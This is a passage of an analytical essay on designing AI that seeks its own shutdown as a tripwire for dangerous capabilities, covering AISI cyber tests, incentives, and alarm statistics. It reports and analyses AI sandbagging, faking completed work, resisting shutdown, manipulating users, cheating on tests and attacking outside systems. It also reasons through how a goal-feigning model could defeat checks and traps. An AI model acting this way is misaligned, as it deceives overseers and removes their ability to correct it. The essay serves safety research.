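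The newest result is much more abrupt, with every model AISI tested either failing every time or succeeding in every run it completed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to complete, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

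Other tests of two of these models show a smaller step. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones and from 17 to 39 on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top category. Earlier in the year, scores on separate tasks also rose less sharply than the number of finished attacks. The Decoder reports scores of 48.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, 52.4 for GPT-5.4 and 68.6 for Mythos Preview.

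A long chain of steps can produce this contrast even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attack. With a 90 per cent chance per step, the model finishes 3 per cent of its attacks. At 96.3 per cent it finishes 30 per cent, and at 98.4 per cent it finishes 60 per cent. The last two completion rates match those of the two versions of Mythos Preview, which in this example differ by about two percentage points in reliability per step. This is only a rough approximation, because real steps aren't equally hard and real models recover from mistakes.

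The same arithmetic suggests how to build an exit that a model can reach before it can do the harm. Suppose the exit is an attack of eight steps, each as hard as a step in the 32-step attack that the developers fear. A model that succeeds at 80 per cent of steps would complete the exit in 17 per cent of attempts, and would have a 60 per cent chance of getting out within five independent attempts. It would complete the full attack in fewer than one in a thousand attempts. So, at least for harms that consist of many similar steps, using a short version of the harm as the exit leaves a wide range of models that are likely to reach shutdown but unlikely to cause the harm.

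OpenAI's models illustrate how much the difficulty of reaching shutdown matters. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in the spring, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol still couldn't solve Zero Energy. If the danger had been an attack like Zero Energy and shutdown had been as hard to reach as finishing The Last Ones, OpenAI would have had an intermediate model that could shut itself down but couldn't yet carry out the attack. If reaching shutdown had been only slightly easier than solving Zero Energy, OpenAI might have gone straight from a model that couldn't shut itself down to one that was already dangerous.

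But The Last Ones itself simulates harm, since AISI describes its target as a small, weakly defended company network, and many real companies have networks like that. Developers who want to protect such companies would have to make shutdown even easier to reach. They could put the button at step 16, halfway along the chain. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, so it must have got that far in at least one run.

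### What a score says about a threshold

Developers can use scores like these to judge whether a certain model, with certain tools and a certain budget, could open an exit built like the test. The scores are less useful for judging where danger begins. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reservations about Zero Energy. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, some Windows security features were off, and the models only had to obtain one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password). Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. The level at which a model becomes dangerous therefore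 depends on whose network it attacks, and an exit should be no harder to open than the worst-defended networks are to compromise.

Even specialists can misjudge how hard a test is. An error in Zero Energy's router let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. If the simulation had been an exit, it would have opened too easily, which is the safer mistake, and its designers could see what had happened because the models got out. If the error had made the network harder to enter, the models would have failed and nobody would have had much reason to look for a fault. AISI also spent five months designing the test, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. An exit that takes as long to build may be too easy for the current models by the time it is ready.

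AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to carry out attacks. Conitzer recommends combining a shutdown goal with other safety techniques, but an AI that has learned to refuse all hacking may also refuse to hack its way to its own shutdown button. It would then keep running despite being able to reach the button, and anyone who later removed the safeguards would have a dangerous model whose hacking ability had never triggered a shutdown. To prevent this, the developers would have to teach the AI that it is allowed to hack only to reach the button.

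A failed attempt is also weaker evidence than a success, because the model might have succeeded with more time. AISI plots progress on The Last Ones against the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model processes, up to 100 million per run. On Zero Energy, a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while one of GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If developers had stopped GPT-6 Astra after a day, they would have seen mostly failures from a model that succeeded in every completed run. Conitzer wants puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never, but whether an AI can reach shutdown through a task like these depends partly on how long the developers let it try.

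## What the AI does while it cannot shut down

While an AI cannot shut itself down, its developers will want it to do some work. Conitzer describes two ways to arrange this. The developers can promise to shut the AI down once it has done a reasonable job at some task, so that work becomes a means to its final goal. Or they can give it a secondary goal, so that it wants to do the work for its own sake. Goldstein and Robinson's proposal relies on the promise of shutdown. Zhang told a critic that his AI "intrinsically wants to do the task" but wants to shut down more.

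### Working for shutdown, or for the work

An AI that works for a promised shutdown doesn't care about the work itself. It only needs the people who control the shutdown button to believe the job is done. If they ask it to fix a program, a convincing report that the program now runs serves its goal as well as a working program does, and it will choose whichever takes less time. A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft noticed this problem and wrote that such an AI "still has most of the standard alignment problems". The commenter thought the advantage was the limit on what the AI can become.

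The AI also has to believe the promise. Developers with a productive AI will be tempted to ask for one more task before they let it shut down, and an AI that expects this gains nothing by finishing the current task.

The promise of shutdown can motivate an AI to do any kind of job. Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving each user a separate shutdown command, so that one AI could run a business and another could write code, both with the same final goal. But, as Slime Mold Time Mold points out, the job has to be easier than self-shutdown, and if a user asks for something very hard, self-shutdown may be easier.

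With a secondary goal, the AI wants the job done and has less reason to fake it, but it may also put off shutting down to keep working. Suppose it can work for 100 hours, each worth 1 point to it, and that shutting down is worth 1,000 points at the start. If that value falls by half a point an hour, an AI that is able to shut down does best to finish the work first. It gets 100 points for the work and 950 for shutting down, a total of 1,050, compared with 1,000 for shutting down immediately. If the value falls by 2 points an hour, waiting brings a total of only 900, so the AI shuts down immediately. For every job they assign, developers therefore have to make the value of shutting down fall by more each hour than an hour's work is worth to the AI.

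A secondary goal also gives a shutdown-seeking AI some of the ordinary reasons to seek power. Conitzer warns that a shutdown-seeking AI may accumulate power as long as it can't shut itself down, and possibly in order to shut itself down. For example, an AI with the secondary goal of selling insurance has the usual reasons to become dangerously persuasive if its developers forgot to let it shut down when it gains that ability. It differs from an ordinary AI mainly in that it won't resist being shut down.

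Zhang's critic asked why anyone would bother with shutdown. If developers can make an AI want to shut down safely, they can presumably use the same tools to make it want to do the job safely. Zhang replied that he was thinking of a middle case, where developers can get an AI to pursue the goal they gave it but can't be sure that it won't kill people along the way. He suggested that shutting down without side effects might be an unusually easy goal to get right, but said he needed to think more about whether that intuition was justified. The critic thought that developers had to get more and more things right, since the AI now had to want a harmless shutdown, want the job somewhat less, and be glad that somebody had created it.

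### A reason to learn the dangerous skill

If hacking would let an AI shut itself down, an AI that wants to shut down has a reason to learn hacking. Zhang listed this as a drawback of his own scheme, but thought it was a bigger problem for some ways of shutting down than for others. He worried least about those that require general problem-solving ability. Those that an AI can discover only by understanding its own situation give an AI without that understanding no reason to pursue them. He expected more trouble with those just outside the field the AI is allowed to work in, because they give it a reason to look there.

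Goldstein and Robinson first reply that other AIs would want such capabilities too. This shows only that nearly every AI has some motive to gain them, and motives differ in strength. An AI that schedules deliveries might do its job very slightly better if it could hack. If the same AI wanted above all to shut down, and could do so only by hacking, then hacking would get it almost everything it wants.

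The advice to make the job the easiest way to shut down is a better defence than the comparison. If the job takes ten hours and learning to hack would take a hundred, an AI that trusts the promise of shutdown has no reason to learn to hack. An AI with only a secondary goal lacks this alternative, because its work brings it no closer to shutdown. The promise therefore gives an AI less reason to learn to hack than a secondary goal does, but more reason to fake the job.

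The training method could teach the AI to open locks even if the AI doesn't want to learn how. If trainers reward the AI for pressing a button behind a lock, each reward also strengthens whatever behaviour opened the lock. They can avoid this by leaving the button unlocked during training, but the AI may then learn only to press buttons that are easy to reach.

The second reply, that the AI would use the capabilities only to shut down, assumes that the tripwire works, so it can reassure only people who were never worried by the objection. Anyone who doubts the tripwire now has to consider an AI that may fail to shut down and has also had a special reason to learn hacking.

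Even if the AI would shut down as soon as it could, it must first learn the skill it needs to do so, and it may practise on real systems. How much damage this could do depends on the skill level the developers require for shutdown. If hacking becomes dangerous at a skill score of 8 and shutdown requires only 5, the AI shuts down before its practice can do much damage. If the developers misjudge and require a score of 8 when hacking is already dangerous at 5, the AI has a reason to keep improving from 5 to 8.

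### How long it keeps trying the door

An AI with a strong goal of shutting down may spend all its time looking for a way to do it. Conitzer calls this "wasted effort" and thinks one of today's language models could conceivably behave this way under a straightforward version of his scheme. He doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. Developers should be able to arrange things so that the AI's best option, after trying for a short while, is to give up and work, at least for a good while.

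In the example with 100 hours, suppose shutting down is worth 1,000 points at the start and 2 points less each hour, while each hour of work is worth 1 point. The AI thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it has the skill to pick the lock. If it has the skill, an hour's attempt succeeds half the time. Its first attempt therefore has a 25 per cent chance of success and is worth about 225 points, after subtracting the work it would miss by shutting down, compared with 1 point for an hour's work.

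Each failure makes the AI less confident that it has the skill. After eight failures, the next attempt has a 0.19 per cent chance of success and is worth about 1.7 points. After nine, the chance is 0.10 per cent and the attempt is worth about 0.9 points, which is less than the AI would get by working. So it gives up after nine hours and works for the other 91.

A much stronger wish to shut down hardly changes this. If shutting down were worth a million points, the AI would give up after 19 failures. How quickly it learns from failure matters far more. Suppose an attempt by a skilled AI succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, so a failure is only weak evidence that the AI lacks the skill. Even with shutdown worth the original 1,000 points, the AI would then spend all 100 hours at the door. This is another reason to follow Conitzer's advice to use puzzles that an AI solves either right away or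 never.

The example also shows that shutdown can't take absolute priority over work. If any chance of shutting down outweighed any amount of work, the AI would keep trying to shut down no matter how many times it failed. Developers have to give shutdown enough priority that the AI shuts down when it can, but not so much that it never does any work when it can't.

Conitzer expects future systems to stop trying to shut themselves down at the right time, because AI companies have a commercial reason to sell systems that make good decisions, for instance when handling a customer's purchases. But he acknowledges that a company might leave out the shutdown goal to save the small amount of time its AI would otherwise spend trying to shut down. An AI that has given up might later become able to shut itself down, so developers could have it try for one hour in every hundred.

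### Wanting to shut down only if dangerous

The conditional goal in Goldstein and Robinson's draft, either to lack the dangerous capability or to shut down, removes the AI's motive to acquire the capability. If success scores 1 and failure (having the capability and still running) scores 0, an AI that can't hack already scores 1. Once it learned to hack, it would have to shut down to succeed, and if shutting down works 99 per cent of the time, its expected score would drop to 0.99, which gives it a small reason not to learn.

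The goal works less well for an AI that doesn't know whether it has the capability, and few AIs could be certain that they are unable to manipulate anybody. If an AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is dangerously persuasive, its expected utility is 0.99 if it keeps running and 1 if it is off. The difference is a hundredth of what it would be under a plain shutdown goal, but an AI that wants nothing else will still look for a way to shut itself down. If it can't find one, it will ask someone to switch it off. It might also test its own persuasiveness, and practising manipulation is a way of getting better at it.

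An AI that is sure it is harmless has nothing to gain from a promised shutdown, so the developers have to add a secondary goal. This goal also gives the AI a reason to keep working despite some doubt that it is harmless. If finishing the job is worth 0.05, the AI keeps working until it thinks the chance that it is dangerous is more than 5 per cent. A dangerous AI that is 97 per cent sure it is harmless would therefore keep working.

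Adding the secondary goal has a worse effect. A harmless AI achieves the conditional goal whether it is on or off, but it can do its job only while it is on. Like Russell's coffee machine, it therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, which an AI with a plain shutdown goal would not have. It may be too weak to resist effectively, provided that the developers named every capability that would help it. If they named hacking but forgot persuasion, the AI could resist by persuading people to leave it on.

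The draft treats "shut down if you develop the dangerous capability" and "shut down if you can" as the same instruction, but they differ whenever a dangerous AI cannot shut down. Under the first, the AI is failing at its most important goal and may do something drastic, while the second leaves it with nothing to achieve, so it carries on as usual.

The conditional goal is hard to turn into a reward function. Trainers would have to reward a harmless AI for staying on and penalise a dangerous one for the same behaviour, so they would need to know which AIs are dangerous. They wanted the tripwire partly because they couldn't count on knowing that. If they rely on tests, an AI that hides its ability gets the same reward as one that lacks it, so training may teach the AI to hide what it can do.

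### Pressure on people, and refusal to work

Goldstein and Robinson find two worries in Soares and colleagues' 2015 objection about manipulation. People might get hurt, or they might keep switching the AI off and get no work from it. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off. Their answer is to start a new version and arrange its surroundings so that misbehaving serves its goal less well than drawing the animals would. They say a decisive objection would have to show that no such arrangement is possible, which they doubt anyone could easily do, though they are less sure about superintelligent agents. A commenter on their draft thought the approach would work for small jobs, but that an AI given a job as hard as automating alignment research would find it far easier to fail catastrophically and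 get switched off than to do the work. Goldstein and Robinson's remedy is also harder to apply to such a job, because people would have to withhold a quick shutdown from an AI that is doing serious damage.

A sophisticated AI might refuse the bargain. Zhang's critic argued that withholding shutdown until the AI works is a threat, and that the AI could ask what sort of agent would never have received it. Developers create the AI because they expect it to give in, so they would have had no reason to create one that never does. Since the AI would have preferred not to exist, it refuses. Zhang answered that developers have already failed if their AI reasons like this, and that they then want it to shut itself down, not finish the job. The critic replied that "I must complete this task and then I'll be shut down" is the same kind of reasoning, so an AI that can understand the offer may also be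 able to work out the case for refusing it. Zhang then fell back on the secondary goal, and suggested that developers might also make the AI value having been created. The secondary goal answers the argument, because an AI that wants to do the job for its own sake isn't giving in to a threat, but it abandons the idea of using shutdown as a reward for work.

### Whether it would be useful

Researchers who would rather build agents that are neutral about shutdown object that an agent that seeks shutdown is unlikely to be of much use. This is true if the agent can reach the button. The locked door is meant to keep the AI working, and in the example above the AI worked for 91 hours out of 100. But that AI had only one door to try and quickly learned that it couldn't open it. An AI with twenty different exits to try, some of which take days, would get much less done.

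Goldstein and Robinson call the loss a "safety tax", meaning the benefits people give up in exchange for safety. They argue that a high tax is itself a danger because some firms will build AIs without the safety measure, and even a few of them could create serious risks. Using the goal only during development would avoid most of the tax.

If developers want a shutdown-seeking AI that disables itself, it has to be useful enough for customers to tolerate it for months. An AI used only for early warning can be useless at everything except shutting itself down. Its developers only have to run it long enough to see whether it succeeds, and they don't need to promise it anything or give it a second goal.

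### A mind that wants to end

One reader of *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* thought people should be strongly biased against the idea on moral grounds. The reader wrote that creating a mind that wishes not to exist might be fine, but might also be like creating someone in constant extreme suffering. Zhang added the concern to his list, but he suspected that most of the intuition came from comparing the AI with suicidal people, and that a frustrated wish for shutdown would probably be no worse than any other frustrated wish. The comparison is doubtful, since people who want to die are usually already in pain, and an AI could want to shut down without anything like pain causing the wish. But developers would make shutdown the AI's strongest wish and then deliberately frustrate that wish for as long as the AI is harmless.

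Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, discuss a related case, which they call cheerfully suicidal AI servants. They assume that the AI has the mental capacities that would earn a human full moral concern. One example, from a Douglas Adams novel, is a talking cow that introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and is eager to be eaten. Another is Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft that joyfully plunges into the Sun to collect data, because its makers gave it the desire to do so before its first thought.

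The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended the creation of willing AI servants if they enjoy their work and would still want it after careful reflection. Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree. They argue that the cow is as valuable as the diners but doesn't see it, and they blame its creators. They propose that an AI with human-grade moral status should have an appropriate appreciation of its own value. They find Sun Probe harder to judge because its mission is worth something, but they are troubled that it never had a chance to want anything else. They therefore also propose that an AI able to reflect on its values should have the time and experience to explore them and perhaps change them.

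A shutdown-seeking AI is worse off than the cow and the probe, which die happily for a purpose they believe in. An AI that works for a promised shutdown has no interest in the purpose of its work. It works because its makers gave it a wish to shut down and won't let it do so until it has finished. Petersen's defence doesn't cover this AI, because it doesn't enjoy the work. A secondary goal would help, because the AI would then at least want to do the work.

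Some would object even if the AI were happy. Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that an AI with human-like moral standing should be ready to stand up for itself, and even inclined to resist when people try to shut it down. He compares creating happy servants to having a child while planning to give it a good life and painlessly kill it at nine, which he considers wrong even if the child would prefer that life to none. He allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as an AI that is the only way to save humanity. A developer might claim this exception for a few test models that could reveal a catastrophic danger, but it would be much harder to claim for thousands of AIs that answer customers' emails.

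Letting an AI explore its values, as Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend, would also undermine the tripwire. An AI that is free to reconsider whether it wants to shut down may decide that it doesn't, and then a chance to shut down won't tempt it. Conversely, developers who later regretted the goal could have trouble removing it. Goldstein and Robinson note that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist losing its goal, because without it the AI would be less likely to shut down.

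Schwitzgebel and Garza's solution is to avoid building any AI whose moral status is unclear. Few people would worry about a simple program in a grid world, but developers want tripwires for their most capable systems, whose moral status is likely to be the most disputed. Slime Mold Time Mold offers squeamish readers a milder design, in which the AI loses points for every second it is active and can put itself to sleep. The blog considers this less safe because an AI that wants to sleep undisturbed might kill everyone who could wake it.

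The objection to keeping such a mind running is easier to answer than the objection to creating it. Developers who only want an early warning can test a model for a few days and then shut it down whatever the result, which achieves its goal. But developers who want months of work from it have to keep it from shutting down that whole time.

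## What a shutdown shows, and what silence shows

Suppose developers leave a model in the locked room for a few days. If it shuts itself down, they will want to know how likely it is to be dangerous. If it is still running at the end, they will want to know how much that should reassure them.

### An AI with a reason to try

The room's main advantage as a test of ability is that the AI's goal gives it a reason to succeed. On an ordinary capability test, an AI may do badly on purpose, because a high score could lead its developers to restrict it, retrain it or cancel its release.

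Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and current models can do it. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to prevent the removal of capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can detect sandbagging. One team trained two of five models to underperform, and a second team tried to identify which two. The second team judged only one of the five correctly, because it flagged all three normal models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. Once it could train the models itself, it judged two correctly.

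In most of these experiments, people gave the model a motive to hide its capabilities. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one study in which a model was instructed to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and another in which a model was told it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection, but largely in tests where it was told to evade monitoring. So models can hide their capabilities, and people struggle to notice, but it is unclear how often a model would do this without prompting.

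Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, point out that if an AI may be sandbagging, its score shows only the least it can do. A shutdown goal would also give developers an upper limit. If an AI really wants to reach the shutdown button and has had a fair chance, but hasn't reached it, developers can conclude that it wasn't able to.

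When an AI achieves shutdown, developers learn only the minimum it can do. A robot that can pick every lock in a building needs to pick only one to get out, so its developers don't learn whether it could pick the others. The AI may also exaggerate its abilities. If developers switch off every AI that seems dangerous, a shutdown-seeking AI has a reason to seem dangerous, so shutdown has to depend on what the AI can do rather than what it claims.

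Developers still have to worry about the AI's motives in the locked room, because it may not want to shut down, just as it may hold back on an ordinary test. The locked room improves on an ordinary test only if developers can instil a shutdown goal more reliably than they can prevent or detect sandbagging. Using both tests helps less than it might seem to, because an AI with hidden aims could ignore the exit and sandbag too.

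### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm occurs when an AI has a dangerous capability but does not shut itself down. Reducing missed alarms often increases false alarms, and vice versa.

Today's agents show a similar trade-off when people ask them to stop. In some of the *ShutdownMod* experiments, agents could not check who had sent a request. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 47.5 per cent of genuine requests on one set of tasks, but it ignored all 32 fake requests that researchers had planted in its files. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4 per cent of the genuine requests, but it stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. These agents had no shutdown goal, and whether they stopped was unrelated to dangerous capabilities. An agent that wanted to stop would presumably be even easier to fool, so an outsider could cause a false alarm by showing it an easy way to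 shut down.

Some invented figures show how much developers could learn from the alarm. Suppose 10 per cent of the models they test are dangerous, counting those that are only just short of it, since a shutdown by one of these is the early warning that developers want. A dangerous model shuts itself down if its goal is intact (a chance of 0.8), an exit fits its dangerous capability (0.9) and it acts promptly (0.95). Multiplying these gives 0.684, so the alarm sounds for 68.4 per cent of dangerous models. Suppose it also sounds for 5 per cent of harmless ones. Of 1,000 models, we would then expect roughly the following:

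| | Shut down | Keep running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

About 60 per cent of the models that shut down are dangerous, compared with about 3.6 per cent of those that keep running. A shutdown is therefore strong evidence of danger, though two in five would be false alarms. Silence is reassuring but doesn't rule danger out. On these figures, developers would miss nearly a third of the dangerous models, which contradicts Goldstein and Robinson's claim that "we will know it" if a carefully designed AI ever escapes our control.

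A shutdown is also weaker evidence of danger when danger was unlikely beforehand. If only 1 per cent of models are dangerous, a shutdown raises the chance to just 12 per cent. More false alarms weaken the evidence too. In the earlier example with twenty exits, a harmless AI had a 33 per cent chance of being able to shut down. At that rate, with the other figures at their original values, a shutdown would mean only a 19 per cent chance of danger.

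Making the exits easier makes silence only slightly more reassuring. Suppose developers weaken the locks until every danger has a matching exit, and false alarms rise from 5 to 20 per cent. The chance of danger after a shutdown falls by half, to 30 per cent, but the chance after silence falls only from 3.6 to 3.2 per cent. Most missed alarms come from models that lack the goal, and weaker locks don't make those models more likely to shut down. If developers instead raised the chance that the goal is intact from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of danger after silence would fall to about 2 per cent.

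### Why more silence adds little

Running the test repeatedly may not justify more confidence in its result, as Kovařík and colleagues explain using the example of an AI that writes code. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI is misaligned (has goals its developers did not intend), and that a misaligned AI would misbehave in 1 per cent of tests. If the tests are independent and the AI passes 1,000 of them, the odds that it is misaligned fall to less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned AI that can recognise a test, and cares only about what happens after its release, will behave well in every test, so further passes provide no more evidence that it is aligned.

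Silence in the locked room has the same weakness, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. A model that lacks the shutdown goal in the first trial will probably lack it in the fifth, so the trials aren't independent. If they were, five silent trials would reduce the chance of danger to about 0.035 per cent, ignoring false alarms.

Suppose the goal is missing from 20 per cent of models, and every dangerous model that has it eventually gets out. The dangerous models without the goal stay silent however long their developers wait. They make up 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of all models, while harmless models make up 0.9. If we again ignore false alarms, the chance that a silent model is dangerous never falls below

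0.02 / (0.02 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 per cent.

This is about sixty times the figure for five independent trials. A capability that no exit covers also stays uncovered from one trial to the next, which raises the limit to 3.0 per cent. On the same assumptions, a single silent trial gives 3.4 per cent, so all the later trials together lower the figure by only about 0.4 percentage points. They would be even less useful if the AI had given up because its earlier attempts failed.

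If harmless models can also set off false alarms, a very long silence may be a worse sign than a short one. Suppose only the goal stays the same between trials, and each trial gives a harmless model that wants to shut down another small chance to do so. After enough trials, nearly every model with the goal will have shut down, whether or not it was dangerous, and most of the models still running will be ones that never had it. On the original figures, the chance of danger falls to about 2.6 per cent after three silent trials, rises back to about 5 per cent after twenty, and eventually returns to its starting value of 10 per cent.

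All this assumes that dangerous models are no more likely than harmless ones to lack the goal. That may be optimistic, because a more capable AI is better at pretending to have it. If half of the dangerous models lack the goal, the limit rises from 2.2 to 5.3 per cent.

### How the goal can be missing

Training may never produce the intended goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a classic experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end learned to go right rather than to look for the coin. In a similar maze experiment, agents skilfully found their way to the corner where the cheese had always been and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the intended goal does not.

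Goldstein and Robinson accept that their proposal still faces this problem. If the shutdown button was always in the second room during training, the robot may have learned to go to the second room. It might then pick the lock, walk in and stand there without pressing the button. Developers would detect this if they had sensors on both the door and the button. If the door is open and the robot is still running, they should take that at least as seriously as a shutdown, because the robot has the ability they feared but lacks the goal that was meant to make it safe.

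An AI may also acquire the goal and later lose it. Goldstein and Robinson compare this to how people change what they want, sometimes on a whim and sometimes deliberately, as when someone fights an addiction. Conitzer speculates that a sufficiently capable AI might start to care about its own survival or learning more about the world.

Goals can also drift in less dramatic ways. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language-model agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market, while other messages urged them to cut emissions. All the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, but many drifted when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. In another experiment, the researchers rewrote an agent's instructions partway through to give it the opposite goal, and two models consistently failed to switch. An AI given its shutdown goal in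 a prompt might similarly lose the goal after reading the records of an agent that ignored its exits, or never adopt it if it was already working on something else. This is a bigger problem for self-disabling, where the goal must last for months, than for an early-warning test that takes a few days.

The AI may also be feigning the goal. In what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, an AI with other aims behaves well while its developers can correct it, and stops once it can safely do so. Goldstein and Robinson set this problem aside, noting that a dangerous AI could have an incentive to behave exactly like a safe one in the laboratory, whatever test people design. Zhang, in the comments under *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, also set aside the case of a superintelligent AI that had secretly come to want something other than shutdown. A proposal can reasonably leave some problems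 to other methods, but developers would most need an alarm for this kind of AI.

There is little sign so far that models feign goals without prompting. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for models that would hide a goal from their overseers and act on it when they believed nobody was watching. None of the 13 open-weight models they tested did so reliably, so they had to create such models through instructions or training. But models are good at recognising tests, which feigning requires. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but revealed that it had noticed in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

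### Checking for the goal with an easy exit

Developers could ask the AI whether it wants to shut down, but they would need a reason to believe the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses a formal model to prove that a training method cannot solve the problem of getting honest reports of an AI's beliefs if the method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. A better check might be to give the AI access to the shutdown button and see whether it presses it.

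This check would expose many models that had failed to learn the goal. Suppose that out of every 100 models, 80 have the goal, 15 lack it and 5 are pretending to have it. The 80 and the 5 press the button, and perhaps 3 of the 15 press it for some other reason, such as having learned to press every button they see. Of the 88 that pass, 8 lack the goal, which is about 9 per cent instead of 20. Silence can then reduce the probability that a model has dangerous capabilities to 1.0 per cent at best, instead of 2.2 per cent. If all 20 models without the goal had been pretending to have it, the check would have made no difference.

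A model that is only pretending to want shutdown may press the button because it expects its developers to turn it on again. If it refuses, they may retrain it and remove its real aims. Pressing is therefore the better choice if the model is more likely to keep running with those aims after a shutdown than after a refusal. Even a 20 per cent chance of a restart could be enough if the model thinks refusing would almost certainly lead to retraining. A language model also usually has little to lose by pressing, because shutting down one process leaves its weights intact.

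The same AI would avoid the difficult exits, because using one would reveal how capable it is. It would press the button when the door is open and appear unable to pick the lock when the door is closed. A weak AI that sincerely wants to shut down behaves the same way, so developers cannot tell the two apart when an AI passes the easy check but uses none of the difficult exits.

Developers might find a clue in the AI's other work. If it finds security holes for its users but never opens an exit that requires the same skill, then it either hasn't noticed the exit or doesn't want to shut down. To avoid suspicion, an AI pretending to lack the skill would also have to do its job badly, which might persuade its developers not to release it.

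Developers could also make the check harder to fake by convincing the AI that the shutdown will be permanent. An AI that wants to shut down would still press the button, while one with other aims should hesitate. The check would also be less likely to misjudge an AI that wants to stay off for good, which might otherwise refuse to shut down because it expects someone to restart it.

Haroen and colleagues tried a method that might make such a claim believable. They gave a model the hidden goal of making sales and tested whether it would withhold unwelcome facts from a customer. When a memo said that monitoring was not working, the model withheld the facts in only 11 per cent of runs, often because it suspected a trap. They then trained it on invented documents that made the memo credible, and the figure rose to 90 per cent. The rate changed little when the model had no reason to think the monitoring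 was off. Developers could do the same with documents about permanent deletion. If the AI became much less willing to press the button, they would have good evidence that it had been pretending to want shutdown.

If the AI kept pressing the button, its developers would have learned less, because it might not have believed the documents. The model in the experiment was also following instructions to hide its goal, and may have been easier to expose than one whose hidden goal came from training. The extra training often damaged the models' reasoning until the researchers found a way to reduce the harm. The method also relies on lying to the AI, but Conitzer's design depends on the AI believing what its developers tell it about the button. The developers could run the check on a copy and then discard it, but later models might read about the trick.

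Another check would be to give the AI two open doors, one leading to the shutdown button and the other apparently leading out of the building. An AI that takes the way out doesn't want shutdown above all else. One that goes to the button may have the right goal, or may have guessed that the other door is a trap. Haroen and colleagues say of such traps in general that taking the bait is evidence of misalignment, but ignoring it isn't evidence that the AI is aligned.

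Even a perfectly realistic trap would have limits. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned AI that can't tell 1,000 tests from the 10,000 real uses that follow if it passes them all. If it wants to misbehave as often as possible after its release, its best plan is to misbehave in about one in every 1,000 cases, which gives it a 37 per cent chance of passing every test. If it needs to escape only once, its best plan is to try in about one in every 4,000 cases, which gives it a 79 per cent chance of passing the tests and a 72 per cent chance of escaping. Such traps also require secrecy. To find out whether the robot really wants what is behind the door, developers may need to keep secrets from it too, although the locked room seemed to avoid this.

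### Which exit it used

The exit an AI uses to shut itself down is a clue to what it can do, which is one reason Zhang advises setting several trip problems. Some exits are also more prone to false alarms than others. Suppose the 68.4 per cent of dangerous models that shut down are split equally between two exits, while 4 per cent of harmless models use the first and 1 per cent use the second. A model that shuts down through the first exit then has a 49 per cent chance of being dangerous, and one that uses the second has a 79 per cent chance.

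The AI may not have used the exit as its developers intended. AISI found that models cheat on its tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions, probing the test software for answers, and attacking systems outside the test. More capable models did not try this more often. A model that found the answers to theory-of-mind puzzles online may have no talent for manipulation. But if it broke into the computer that stored the answers, it has shown that it can hack, even though the exit was built to detect a different ability. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a test was scored.

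Investigators therefore need a record of how the AI reached the button, stored where the AI can't alter it. They also have to rule out outside help. If a robot is found switched off beside an open door, it may have picked the lock, or someone may have left the door open.

Even a complete record of a shutdown would cover only the method the AI used. An AI that can both hack and manipulate people will use whichever method shuts it down sooner, and it will be off before it has any reason to try the other. If it used hacking, its developers learn something about its hacking ability but can't conclude that it was unable to manipulate people.

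## What developers do after the alarm

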